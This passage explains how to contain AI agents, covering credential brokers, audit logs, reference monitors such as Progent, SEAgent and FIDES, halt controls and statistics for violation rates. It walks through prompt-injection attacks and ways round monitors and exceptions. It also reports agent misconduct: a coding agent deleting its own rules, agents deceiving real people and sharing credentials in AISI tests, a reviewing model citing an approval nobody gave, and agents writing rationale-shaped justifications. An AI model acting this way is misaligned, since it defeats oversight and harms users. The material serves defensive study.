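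These ratings are the researchers' own judgments. They ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent instead of a model, and judged CrewAI and AutoGen from their code and MCP from its specification. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. Practice may be worse than the specifications suggest. The researchers cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers. More than 40% offered tools without any authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw in their OAuth implementation.

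Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each hop it issues a narrower token tied to the receiving agent, and it checks every tool call and logs the chain. They compared it with a typical set-up where all agents share one broad credential. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 under the shared credential and an average of 1.5 under the broker. This difference follows almost entirely from the design, since the broker allows only what the scenario delegated, but it does show how much the damage depends on the credential. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, as any sound signature scheme should. A stolen token worked if the thief could also present the victim agent's identity, so the protection depends on how reliably agents are identified.

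Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. But Dantuluri and Sundi haven't tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the frameworks, and they haven't released its code.

### What the agent's own records add, and what they cost

Elastic's analysts could see from process logs that Claude Code had opened a tunnel on a developer's Mac, but not whether the developer had asked for one. A harness can supplement such logs by recording the request in the user's words, each tool call with its arguments, the documents the agent had read by then, and who approved which step.

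The harness's record of a tool call is good evidence because the harness receives the call itself, but the model's explanation of the call is much weaker evidence. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on how people delegate to agents, warns that an agent optimised for approval "will fill a rationale field with a rationale-shaped string". Approval should likewise come from a click that the harness registered, not from anything a model wrote, because the reviewing model in He and colleagues' server trial cited an approval that the user had never given.

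OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through records of this kind, but late. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests and had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors to have its models review the older records, which amount to around 50 petabytes of data.

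Few companies will face costs on that scale. If each run left a megabyte of text, a company with 10,000 runs a month would collect 10 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick. Reading it is harder, because at one minute per run, 10,000 runs would take a person 167 hours. A company will probably have software pick out the runs that a person should see.

The loss of privacy affects small companies as much as large ones. People tell an assistant things they would not put in a database query, such as why they need sick leave. Jones and colleagues advise putting as little personal data in tokens as possible, and in some cases only a pseudonym for the user. A company can follow that advice and still trace requests if a few authorised staff hold the list that links pseudonyms to names. Prompts are harder to anonymise, because removing the name doesn't hide an employee who has described her own situation.

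Detailed logs can also cause the silent privilege escalation they are meant to expose. If the harness stores everything the marketing agent reads, its log will come to include customer records, and a security analyst who isn't allowed to open the customer database can read them there. The analyst's effective privilege has grown, and again no access check has failed. The company can restrict who reads the log, or store the query and a digital fingerprint of the result instead of the result. With the fingerprint, an investigator could confirm that the agent had read a particular version of a record, but would have to open the record separately to see its contents.

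### The right name beside the wrong action

Suppose an employee's AI assistant obeys a planted instruction to forward her mail to a stranger. The token correctly names her and the assistant, and the action is within the rights they share because both may forward her mail. The log points to her although she is innocent, which may be worse for her than a log with no name. The fuller record would help to clear her by showing that she asked only for a summary and that the order first appeared in a stranger's message. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that audits must distinguish an agent's own failure from a malicious instruction.

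Dantuluri and Sundi's broker stops an agent from using authority that nobody delegated for the task. But if the task includes forwarding mail, a hijacked agent can still forward it to the wrong person. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore claim too much when they report that the broker blocks the confused deputy, which they define as an agent that an attacker manipulates into using legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose.

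Naming both the manager and the agent in each token would not have prevented the e-mail that revealed the lawyer's salary. If the manager had the right to take each of the agent's steps, then every step fell within the rights the two shared. The log would have shown immediately that the manager was the person to ask, but the manager could truthfully have answered that the request was for an overview of each department.

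## Enforcing limits outside the model

The rule of intersection can't stop an assistant from obeying a planted instruction to forward its user's mail, because the assistant and the user both have the right to forward it. The company needs a tighter limit, based on what the user asked for or where the instruction came from, and has to enforce it in software that the planted instruction can't influence.

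Security engineers call such software a reference monitor. James Anderson set out the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, with three requirements. The monitor must check every attempt to use a resource, the programs it restrains must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Agent products often fall short of this. Bosch's coding agent could delete the rules that restricted it because they were stored in a file it could edit. In He and colleagues' server trial, the final check was itself a language model, which nobody can analyse completely. An agent with a command shell may also be able to contact a service directly, bypassing the tool that the harness checks.

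### Why a fixed rule can bind a variable agent

Suppose a policy allows a set A of tool calls. Each time the model proposes a call a, the monitor applies

`if a ∈ A, carry out a; otherwise, refuse`

No call outside A takes effect, however the model came to propose it. A different random choice, a rounding error or a planted instruction can change what the model proposes, but not A.

A policy that lists permitted actions can block bad calls that its writer didn't predict. Sophos needed one rule to stop Codex from downloading a file with certutil and another when it switched to bitsadmin. A list of permitted ways to download files would have blocked both, along with any other unlisted tool.

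Limits enforced outside the model guarantee little if they permit a large set of actions. A policy that lets an agent run any shell command barely restrains it, and a rule about particular commands is easy to get around because the agent can write a script and run that instead. An e-mail tool is easier to control because it has a separate field for the recipient, which a rule can check against a list. The agent's behaviour within the permitted set still varies as much as it would without the limits.

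*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) lists privilege separation, information-flow tracking, sandboxing and policy checks among the defences that work outside the model. Researchers have built and tested several such systems since 2025. The systems differ mainly in whether their rules refer to the task, the path an instruction took, or the data.

### Permissions for a single task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor whose policy covers one task at a time. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an e-mail headed "TODOs for the week". Before the agent starts, a language model reads the request and the list of tools and writes a policy that allows a single call, a search for that e-mail.

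1. The agent finds the e-mail, which asks for a summary of the user's recent mail on Slack. The policy model proposes three more permissions, to read mail, look up Slack details and post to Slack.
2. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy model narrows the posting rule so that messages can go only to that name.
3. The agent reads twenty recent e-mails. One contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.
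4. The agent obeys and calls the e-mail tool. No rule allows this, so the monitor refuses and returns an error message that tells the agent to continue with the user's task.
5. The agent posts the summary.

The to-do list and the stranger's order reach the agent in the same way, as text from a tool, and both call for permissions that the agent lacks. The policy model could fall for the stranger's order too. Progent therefore passes each proposed policy P′ to a solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, which tests whether

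`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

where A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows. If the condition holds, the new policy takes effect at once. If P′ would permit even one call that P refuses, somebody has to approve it, however many other permissions it removes. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, as they do along a chain of delegation.

This guarantee assumes an honest user. If John had asked this kind of agent why customers leave, the policy model would probably have written a policy that allowed reading customer records, because his task required it. A company can add fixed rules that override the task's policy, but someone has to write them.

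Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. The instructions succeeded in 39.9% of attempts against an undefended agent based on GPT-4o and in 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues don't report how much time or how many tokens Progent adds, although writing and updating the policies requires extra model calls.

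These results provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Most of the reduction came from the initial policy, which on its own cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but the experiment assumed that the reviewer would always reject a malicious address. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text may lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver would detect this, but it can't determine whether the new permission is justified.

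On AgentDojo, 6% of policy updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues consider this a low burden, and it probably is for one user. But a company with 10,000 runs a month and five updates per run would receive 3,000 approval requests a month, enough for staff to start clicking "allow" by reflex, a habit NIST warns about.

Developers can build Progent into an agent, or users can run it as a proxy between an existing agent and its outside tools. Calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through the proxy, so for those tools it fails Anderson's requirement to check every access.

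### Rules about the path an order took

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that apply to every program and user, as in Linux's SELinux security module. This avoids having a model write a policy for each task. The administrator labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. Agents and databases have simpler labels.

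As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of which tool, database or agent has passed information to which. Before each tool call, it looks for a path in the graph that matches a rule. One of the rules is, in simplified form,

`unverified agent → anything → tool above low sensitivity:  deny`

Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a home that has an agent for its door locks. The owner installs a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does and would carry out the request. A check on the last call alone would find nothing wrong. SEAgent traces the request back to the unverified search agent and blocks it. A similar rule prevents content from an untrusted outside tool from leading to a sensitive write or command.

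SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so it blocks only the kinds of path that someone has listed. Progent would refuse such a call. None of the four rules that Ji and colleagues tested would stop John, because they restrict paths from tools, agents and databases and have no label for users. They also would not stop an agent that found a colleague's token in an internal system that the company had labelled as trusted.

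On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions planted in tool output, 7% to 46% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, depending on the type of harm. Ji and colleagues added attacks through poisoned databases, which succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases. SEAgent stopped all of these too. For attacks between agents, they had only case studies, such as the door lock.

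The SEAgent evaluation tested ordinary tasks on a different benchmark, API-Bank, rewritten so that each task needed only one request. SEAgent made 74.7% of its tool calls correctly on tasks with one tool, compared with 70.3% for the undefended agent. It did worse on tasks with two tools (71.3% against 79.3%) and slightly better on longer tasks. A rule against acting on outside material will obstruct tasks that require doing so. Because the attacks and the ordinary tasks came from different benchmarks, the results don't show how much work SEAgent would allow in the settings where it blocked every attack.

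Checking the rules took 3 to 6 milliseconds. SEAgent's memory component, which chooses what to carry over from earlier requests, increased the time for one-tool tasks on API-Bank from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds and token use by about a third. In longer conversations among several agents, SEAgent used 32% to 39% fewer tokens than the comparison system because it cleared old material from the context, but Ji and colleagues enforced no policies in those runs.

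SEAgent raised only two false alarms on API-Bank. In both, an agent had read Wikipedia before it tried to store health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so SEAgent would also treat instructions planted there as trusted.

### Labels that travel with the data

SEAgent's rules apply to whole tools and agents, whereas information-flow control labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached when an agent copies or summarises it. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is one such system. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes the order of the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from outside material. The software that runs the program tags each fact with its source and who may read it,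 then checks those tags against a policy before every tool call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper, present a similar system called FIDES. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. Each value has two labels, one for whether an outsider could have influenced it and one for who may read it. When the agent combines x and y, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and

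`readers(x with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)`

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise her three latest e-mails and forward the summary to her manager, Ben. All three e-mails went to both Ana and Ben. Carl wrote the first, Dora the second and a stranger the third. The stranger's e-mail contains an instruction to forward Ana's inbox to the stranger. If only the sender and recipients of an e-mail may read it, then only Ana and Ben may read anything drawn from all three.

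| Step | Could an outsider have influenced it? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | no (trusted) | anyone |
| The planning model calls the mail tool | no (trusted) | anyone |
| The harness stores the e-mails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name | yes (untrusted) | Ana and Ben |
| A separate model with no tools summarises them into a second variable | yes (untrusted) | Ana and Ben |
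| The planning model proposes to send the second variable to Ben | the call and the recipient are trusted, the message is untrusted | Ana and Ben |

Before the message leaves, the monitor applies two rules:

`the call and the recipient are trusted`

`recipients ⊆ readers(message)`

Both rules hold, so Ben gets the summary. The stranger's order reached only the model without tools. If the planning model had opened the variable and obeyed the order, its next call would have been untrusted, and the first rule would have blocked it. The second rule would also have blocked it, because the stranger is not permitted to read the whole inbox. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies this use of two models as the step that keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

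The same rules can block legitimate requests. If Dora had written to Ana alone, Ana would be the summary's only permitted reader, and the monitor would block the agent from sending it to Ben. A company can waive the second rule when the call is trusted, on the assumption that Ana knows what she is sharing. If she asks the agent to use an address given in one of the e-mails, the recipient is untrusted and the monitor blocks the call, even if the address is genuine.

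Some tasks require the planner to learn something from outside text, such as whether any e-mail contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no. Such an answer can't contain an instruction to forward the inbox, so a policy may let the planner act on the answer. An outsider could still cause a false yes and supply the details of a meeting that nobody wants.

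### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo, with GPT-4o. Without any rules, an ordinary agent fell for 152 injections. With the rules switched on, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES fell for any. The cost was in ordinary work:

| AgentDojo setting | Tasks completed by an ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
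| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent 84%. Many of the failures were refusals required by the policy. Several banking tasks, for instance, told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an attacker could get the agent to transfer money. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score in travel from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss should disappear as models improve, but the refusals required by the policy will remain.

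The count of zero successful attacks depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a real company can't know which fields future attacks will use. They also manually reviewed and reclassified the few cases that the benchmark had scored as successful attacks. Some were actions that the policy permitted, such as sending a Slack message without a link. The result therefore shows only that no attack violated the policy, and attackers could still cause actions that it permitted.

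The proof covers only direct data flows. If an agent e-mails Ben only when an account is overdrawn, anyone who sees the e-mail being sent learns something about the balance, whatever the message says, and the proof does not cover this leak. The proof also assumes a deterministic model, although the check before each call works the same way for a non-deterministic one.

Reports differ on whether CaMeL makes agents less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all of AgentDojo's injections with comparable task performance, while Shi and colleagues, who built a competing system, write that it reduces the agent's usefulness. Ji and colleagues found a way to attack it. In their example, a homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text containing a different ID to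 the message. CaMeL followed its plan exactly, reading the message and then granting access, but it gave that access to the attacker.

A policy that required a trusted ID would have prevented this, but it would also have locked out the daughter, whose ID came in the same message.

Labels can keep restricted data from John if the monitor also checks the agent's answers. FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, although Costa and colleagues note that it could check replies too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives every reply channel its own label, so that a public chat can't receive internal data. It also labels what the agent saves in memory, to keep one user's data out of another's session. If customer record 8841 carried a list of the people allowed to open it, the monitor could check the list for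 John's name and withhold the answer if he wasn't on it. The agent could still fetch the same record for the analyst.

### Policies that remember earlier actions

The purchasing agent that bought three items at $90 passed every check on single purchases. A monitor with a memory could have stopped it at the third. Such a policy decides on the basis of the whole run so far:

`allow(a_t) depends on a_t and on a_1, a_2, …, a_{t−1}`

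For the purchasing agent, the monitor only needs to store the day's total. For the Chinese Wall policy, it needs a list of the companies whose files an analyst has opened. For the insurer, it would have to repeat its test when the late document arrives and hold the quote until a manager has seen it.

SEAgent's graph is a memory of this kind, and one of SEAgent's rules forbids sending e-mail after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data. Costa and colleagues write that FIDES could easily record all labelled actions and check any condition against that record, but their experiments use only rules about the latest call.

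These policies can stop a combination of steps if someone can define the forbidden result in terms of recorded events. The e-mail that revealed the lawyer's salary is harder to stop. If the team leaders may read both the staff directory and the average pay by department, labels alone would not block it, because intersecting the two lists of permitted readers keeps everyone who may read both sources. The monitor would need a separate rule about averages over small groups.

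A monitor needs enough history to catch violations spread across several requests, but keeping too much can cause false alarms. SEAgent clears its graph after each user request, except for links to earlier material that its memory component retrieves. An agent that sent the staff list on Monday and the averages on Tuesday might therefore escape a rule that would have caught both in one request. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who searches the web and later asks for a photo, which a monitor with a longer memory would mistake for an attack. A company with several agents would also have to combine their histories, since the marketing agent that announced the secret Titan project had no record of where the name came from.

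A monitor that can only refuse actions can prevent an agent from deleting a backup, but it can't ensure that the agent restores a setting it has changed or tells a customer about a mistake.

### When no action is both safe and useful

Refusing is usually safe, but a company that wanted its agent to do nothing would not have installed it. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, work out when a monitor can do better than refuse. The monitor has incomplete information, so several situations may fit what it has recorded. Let safe(x, a) be the set of responses to a proposed action a that would be safe in situation x. The monitor can guarantee safety only with a response in

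`⋂ safe(x, a), taken over every situation x that fits its information`

If waiting is the only action in this set, no rule can guarantee both safety and progress. To guarantee both, the monitor needs more information or more power to act.

They demonstrated this with a simulated service in which a model proposed updates to records. At each moment, one of two servers was in charge. The monitor could send an update to server A or server B, or hold it, and an update sent to the wrong server broke the rules. If the monitor couldn't tell which server was in charge, its options were

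`safe(A in charge) = {send to A, hold}`

`safe(B in charge) = {send to B, hold}`

and only holding was safe in both cases. Zhong and Zhu ran 450 episodes with a fully equipped monitor and 450 with each of three weakened ones. In each group, 428 episodes contained only valid proposals from the model:

| What the monitor lacked | Broken rules | Tasks completed | Completions it could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
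| Nothing | 0 | 428 of 428 | 428 |
| Knowledge of which server was in charge | 0 | 0 of 428 | 0 |
| Permission to use server B | 0 | 410 of 428 | 410 |
| Proof that an update had taken effect | 0 | 410 of 428 | none |

The monitor without access to server B still finished most tasks because server B was seldom needed, but it could not guarantee finishing any particular one. The monitor in the last row received the same acknowledgement whether or not an update had worked. It moved on after each update because repeating one might have carried it out twice. This might have left some updates undone, and the monitor could never confirm that a task was complete.

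None of the episodes involved an attack, and the outcomes follow almost entirely from how Zhong and Zhu built the service, so the table illustrates their argument more than it tests it. The argument does explain the case of the daughter at the front door. If the ID in the message is hers, the agent may grant access or wait, but if it is an attacker's, the agent may only wait. The monitor can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to wait.

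Asking the owner helps only if he can tell the two situations apart. If the prompt shows only that the agent is about to grant someone access to the front door, he has nothing to check, because he requested exactly that. He can check the ID if the prompt shows it and he knows his daughter's. Volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer forbidden requests when the display showed a call's exact arguments.

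### Policies with gaps, and exceptions to them

All these systems depend on policies or labels that a person or a model wrote beforehand. Progent has a language model write its task policies. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 label the API-Bank tools and then checked the labels by hand. If a tool that opens doors is labeled "low sensitivity", SEAgent will enforce the wrong rule every time. This is still better than a model that occasionally misbehaves, because an administrator who finds the wrong label can correct it for all future runs.

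A correct policy can also permit a harmful action. A rule that allowed deletion only inside the old test copy might not have saved the developer's 48,000 files, because junctions in that folder led elsewhere. The rule would have had to check where each path actually led. In Ana's case, the stranger's e-mail could contain an instruction to write an empty or false summary. If the model that has no tools followed it, the monitor would send that summary to Ben. Shi and colleagues exclude a related attack from their tests, in which a seller uses a web page to persuade an agent to choose its product over other legitimate options. The agent is allowed to buy any of them, so there is no forbidden call to refuse.

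Exceptions gradually weaken a strict policy. When one of SEAgent's rules requires the user's consent, the user can choose "always allow this pattern". SEAgent then adds a permanent rule for that path and gives it priority over the others. Suppose an employee approves the path from a web search to her calendar so that her agent can add conference dates. The next page the agent finds may contain a planted instruction to invite a stranger to her meetings, and the new rule will allow the invitation. Progent's expansions carry less of this risk because each policy belongs to one task.

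A company can limit the damage by giving each exception an expiry date and restricting it to particular arguments, such as events with no outside guests. Either measure means more prompts and more work for whoever maintains the rules.

### Containing an agent when the policy fails

Because policies have gaps, companies also need controls that don't depend on judging each action correctly. Three widely used ones are sandboxes, short-lived credentials and a means of halting the agent. They fit the call by Whitehouse, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for more than detection alone.

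A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. It needs no labels or description of the user's purpose, and it still holds if someone has misconfigured the policy inside it. But it treats everything within its boundary the same way. The agents in AISI's tests deceived real people without leaving their sandbox. The sandbox could have prevented this by letting them connect only to the sites that supplied their tools. A monitor that inspected each message could have allowed wider access, but it would have needed a policy about what an agent may say to strangers.

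Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake or theft can be exploited. The token used to publish the altered version of Cline still worked eight days after the exposure had ended. If it had expired within an hour, the intruder would have had to use it almost at once. Expiry does not stop an agent that acts quickly while its credential is valid, as the one at PocketOS did. PocketOS needed a rule against deletion, or a delay like the one Railway later introduced.

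A halt control can stop an agent that is already misbehaving if somebody notices in time. AISI's shutdown came only after days of misconduct. Software could act sooner by halting an agent automatically after certain refusals, for example when the agent has tried three ways around the same block. Honest agents also try to get around blocks, so automatic halts would sometimes interrupt useful work.

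Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Zhong and Zhu designed their simulated service so that holding an update was always safe. But an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database may leave some records in each database, with staff unsure which copy is correct. A company that installs a halt control for such an agent therefore also needs a way to finish or reverse the job without the agent.

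## Measuring how often an agent breaks a rule

A monitor outside the model leaves the agent free to choose among permitted actions. If an expense agent may read the shared drive, the monitor can't determine whether a particular claim required a particular file. The company therefore has to measure how often the agent opens files it has no reason to open. Because the agent's behavior varies from run to run, the tester should estimate a rate and report the uncertainty in that estimate. Goel's agent used an unnecessary command shell in four of ten runs, which by a standard calculation is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 17% and 69%.

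### What the rate refers to

Suppose the company's rule is that the expense agent opens only the claimant's receipts and the expense policy. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent breaks this rule:

`v = P(a run breaks rule R | tasks D, permissions A, version M)`

D is the mix of tasks, A is what the agent is allowed to do, and M is the exact model with its harness and settings. A change in any of them can change the rate. The agent can't break the rule on the shared drive without access to it. With access, it may break the rule mostly on claims with a missing receipt, so the rate depends on how many such claims are in the test. "Our agent breaks policy 0.5% of the time" has no definite meaning without R, D, A and M. The rate is per run, not per tool call.

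Silent escalation sets off no alert, so the tester also needs another way to recognise violations. A program can read the harness's log to check whether the agent broke a rule about which files it may open. A person or another model has to judge whether it broke a rule against revealing more than the requester needs. Bhardwaj (2026) warns in *AgentAssay*, a paper on testing agents repeatedly, that using a model as judge adds randomness. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of compliant runs, it will report about 30 false violations in 3,000 such runs, enough to hide a true violation rate of 0.1%.

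### When the tester finds no violation

The company runs its agent 300 times on claims drawn at random from last year's files and finds no violation. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is v and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − v)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

`(1 − v)^n = 0.05,   so   v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. For 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%. An agent that breaks the rule more often than that would do so at least once in more than 95% of 300-run tests. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and one in a million takes about three million.

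Bhardwaj puts the cost of one complex run with a frontier model at $5 to $15. At that price, 3,000 runs cost $15,000 to $45,000, and the company would have to pay again after a model update.

A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. If a developer then rewrites the agent's instructions, she has to start counting again, because the 299 clean runs tested the old version. If she changes nothing and repeats the test until she gets a clean batch, that batch is worthless as evidence. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% completes 300 runs without a violation about 5% of the time, so the chance of at least one clean batch in 14 is about even.

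### Ten bad runs in 122

When a test does find violations, the tester can calculate an interval with a lower and an upper end. One common method is the Wilson interval. With p as the observed share of bad runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

`( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)`

In the AI Security Institute's July tests, 10 of 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions against real targets. That is 8.2%, with an interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. But the runs used seven models:

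| Models | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

None of the three observed rates for separate models or groups lies inside the pooled interval. The pooled rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs the institute gave each model. If Mythos 5 had done all 122 runs at its observed rate, about 26 would have been bad. The tasks were also mixed, since the exercise compared an existing simulated network with a newly built one, according to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026).

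The last row has the same fault, because it pools five models with about nine runs each. Nine clean runs only rule out a rate above about 28%. The institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason not to treat those zeros as evidence of safety. It put models into simulated copies of the original test and found problems that were most prominent in Mythos 5, but other models from several providers gave similar results.

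Even the interval for Mythos 5 alone is too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Later agents reused an earlier agent's accounts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that one agent had published its GitHub credentials so that the others could find them.

### One success in k attempts, or k out of k

Testers who repeat a task k times can report how often at least one attempt succeeds or how often all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, these are

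`at least one of k:  1 − (1 − q)^k`

`all k:              q^k`

An agent that handles a claim correctly 90% of the time is almost certain to get it right at least once in ten attempts, but it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. The company files each claim once and wants every one to be right, so a report of the agent's reliability should use the lower figure. Success in at least one attempt is a fair measure for a coding agent if automatic tests can pick out the good attempt and the bad ones do no harm. It is also the right measure of an attack, because an attacker who sends ten e-mails needs only one to work.

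In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much repeated attempts raise the success rate of attacks on an agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its prompt-injection tests on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each.

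If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success for every attack, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80% figure means that some attacks kept failing while others worked almost at once, so the formula doesn't hold for an average over attacks with different success rates. The average also treats all five tasks as equally serious. CAISI points out that stealing the files had a low success rate but would do far more damage than the harmless e-mail. Getting the agent to run a malicious program was both serious and often successful.

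These rates are for a model that is now two years old. About a year after publishing them, CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Some models were far more resistant than others, and more capable models were not always more resistant.

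### AgentAssay and the inconclusive verdict

A conventional software test gives a pass or a fail. AgentAssay, the testing tool that Bhardwaj describes, adds a third verdict for cases in which the tester hasn't run the agent often enough to know. The developer sets a minimum success rate θ. The agent passes if the whole Wilson interval lies at or above θ and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example θ is 85%, and the agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten:

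| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |

To save runs, AgentAssay can use a sequential test, a method that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Instead of fixing the number of runs beforehand, the tester keeps a score and stops when it crosses a limit. Suppose she wants to tell an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that has slipped to 80%. After each run, she adds the logarithm of how much likelier the result would be from the worse agent:

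`success:  ln(0.80 / 0.90) = −0.118`

`failure:  ln(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.693`

If the tester accepts a 5% chance of failing the better agent and a 10% chance of passing the worse one, the agent passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89. Twenty straight successes are enough to pass, and five straight failures are enough to fail.

Bhardwaj compared this sequential test with a fixed 100 runs on four models and three kinds of task, such as routing customers' support requests. It stopped after 22 runs on average, 78% fewer. But every run succeeded, so the average of 22 follows from the chosen limits, and there was no drop in success for either method to detect. Bhardwaj therefore reports a detection power of zero for both. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation.

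The saving also comes from asking an easy question, since 22 clean runs only rule out a violation rate above 12.7%. To distinguish a violation rate of 0.1% from one of 1% with the same error limits, a sequential test needs 249 clean runs before it can pass the agent. It can still save a lot of money on a bad agent, because two early violations would be enough to fail it.

Another AgentAssay method reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of features such as its length and the structure of its steps, then tests whether the fingerprints have shifted. It detected changes with 86% power. This could warn a company that its provider has quietly replaced the model, but a fingerprint doesn't show whether the agent obeys the rule. The full system saved 100% of the cost by reanalysing old recordings instead of running the agent. Old recordings can't show what a new version will do, so it has to be run live,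 as Bhardwaj concedes. The runs averaged only 106 to 561 tokens, depending on the model, so the results provide little evidence about long jobs.

### A contract with room for recovery

Some rules matter less than others, and an agent can correct some lapses before they do harm. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), on which AgentAssay builds, therefore separates hard rules, which the agent must never break, from soft ones. The contract also includes a probability p, a tolerance δ and a recovery window of k steps.

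Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, state the conditions exactly. At step t, let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft rules that the agent obeys. Provided the session starts from permitted conditions, the agent satisfies the contract if

`P( C_hard(t) = 1 at every step ) ≥ p`

`P( whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps ) ≥ p`

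Suppose the expense agent has five soft rules on things like tone and message length, with δ = 0.2 and k = 3. If it breaks one rule, its soft score is 0.8, which the contract tolerates. If it breaks two, the score is 0.6, and the agent has three steps to bring it back to 0.8. The agent can't take back an e-mail to a stranger, so a rule against sending one has to be hard.

The condition on hard rules limits the violation rate. With p = 0.99, at most 1% of sessions may contain a hard violation. Averaging C_hard over all steps would be a poor substitute, because an agent that breaks one of 20 hard rules in one of ten steps in every session would still average 99.5%. In Bhardwaj's trials of seven models over 1,980 sessions, compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100% depending on the model. Successful recovery from soft violations ranged from 17% to 100%.

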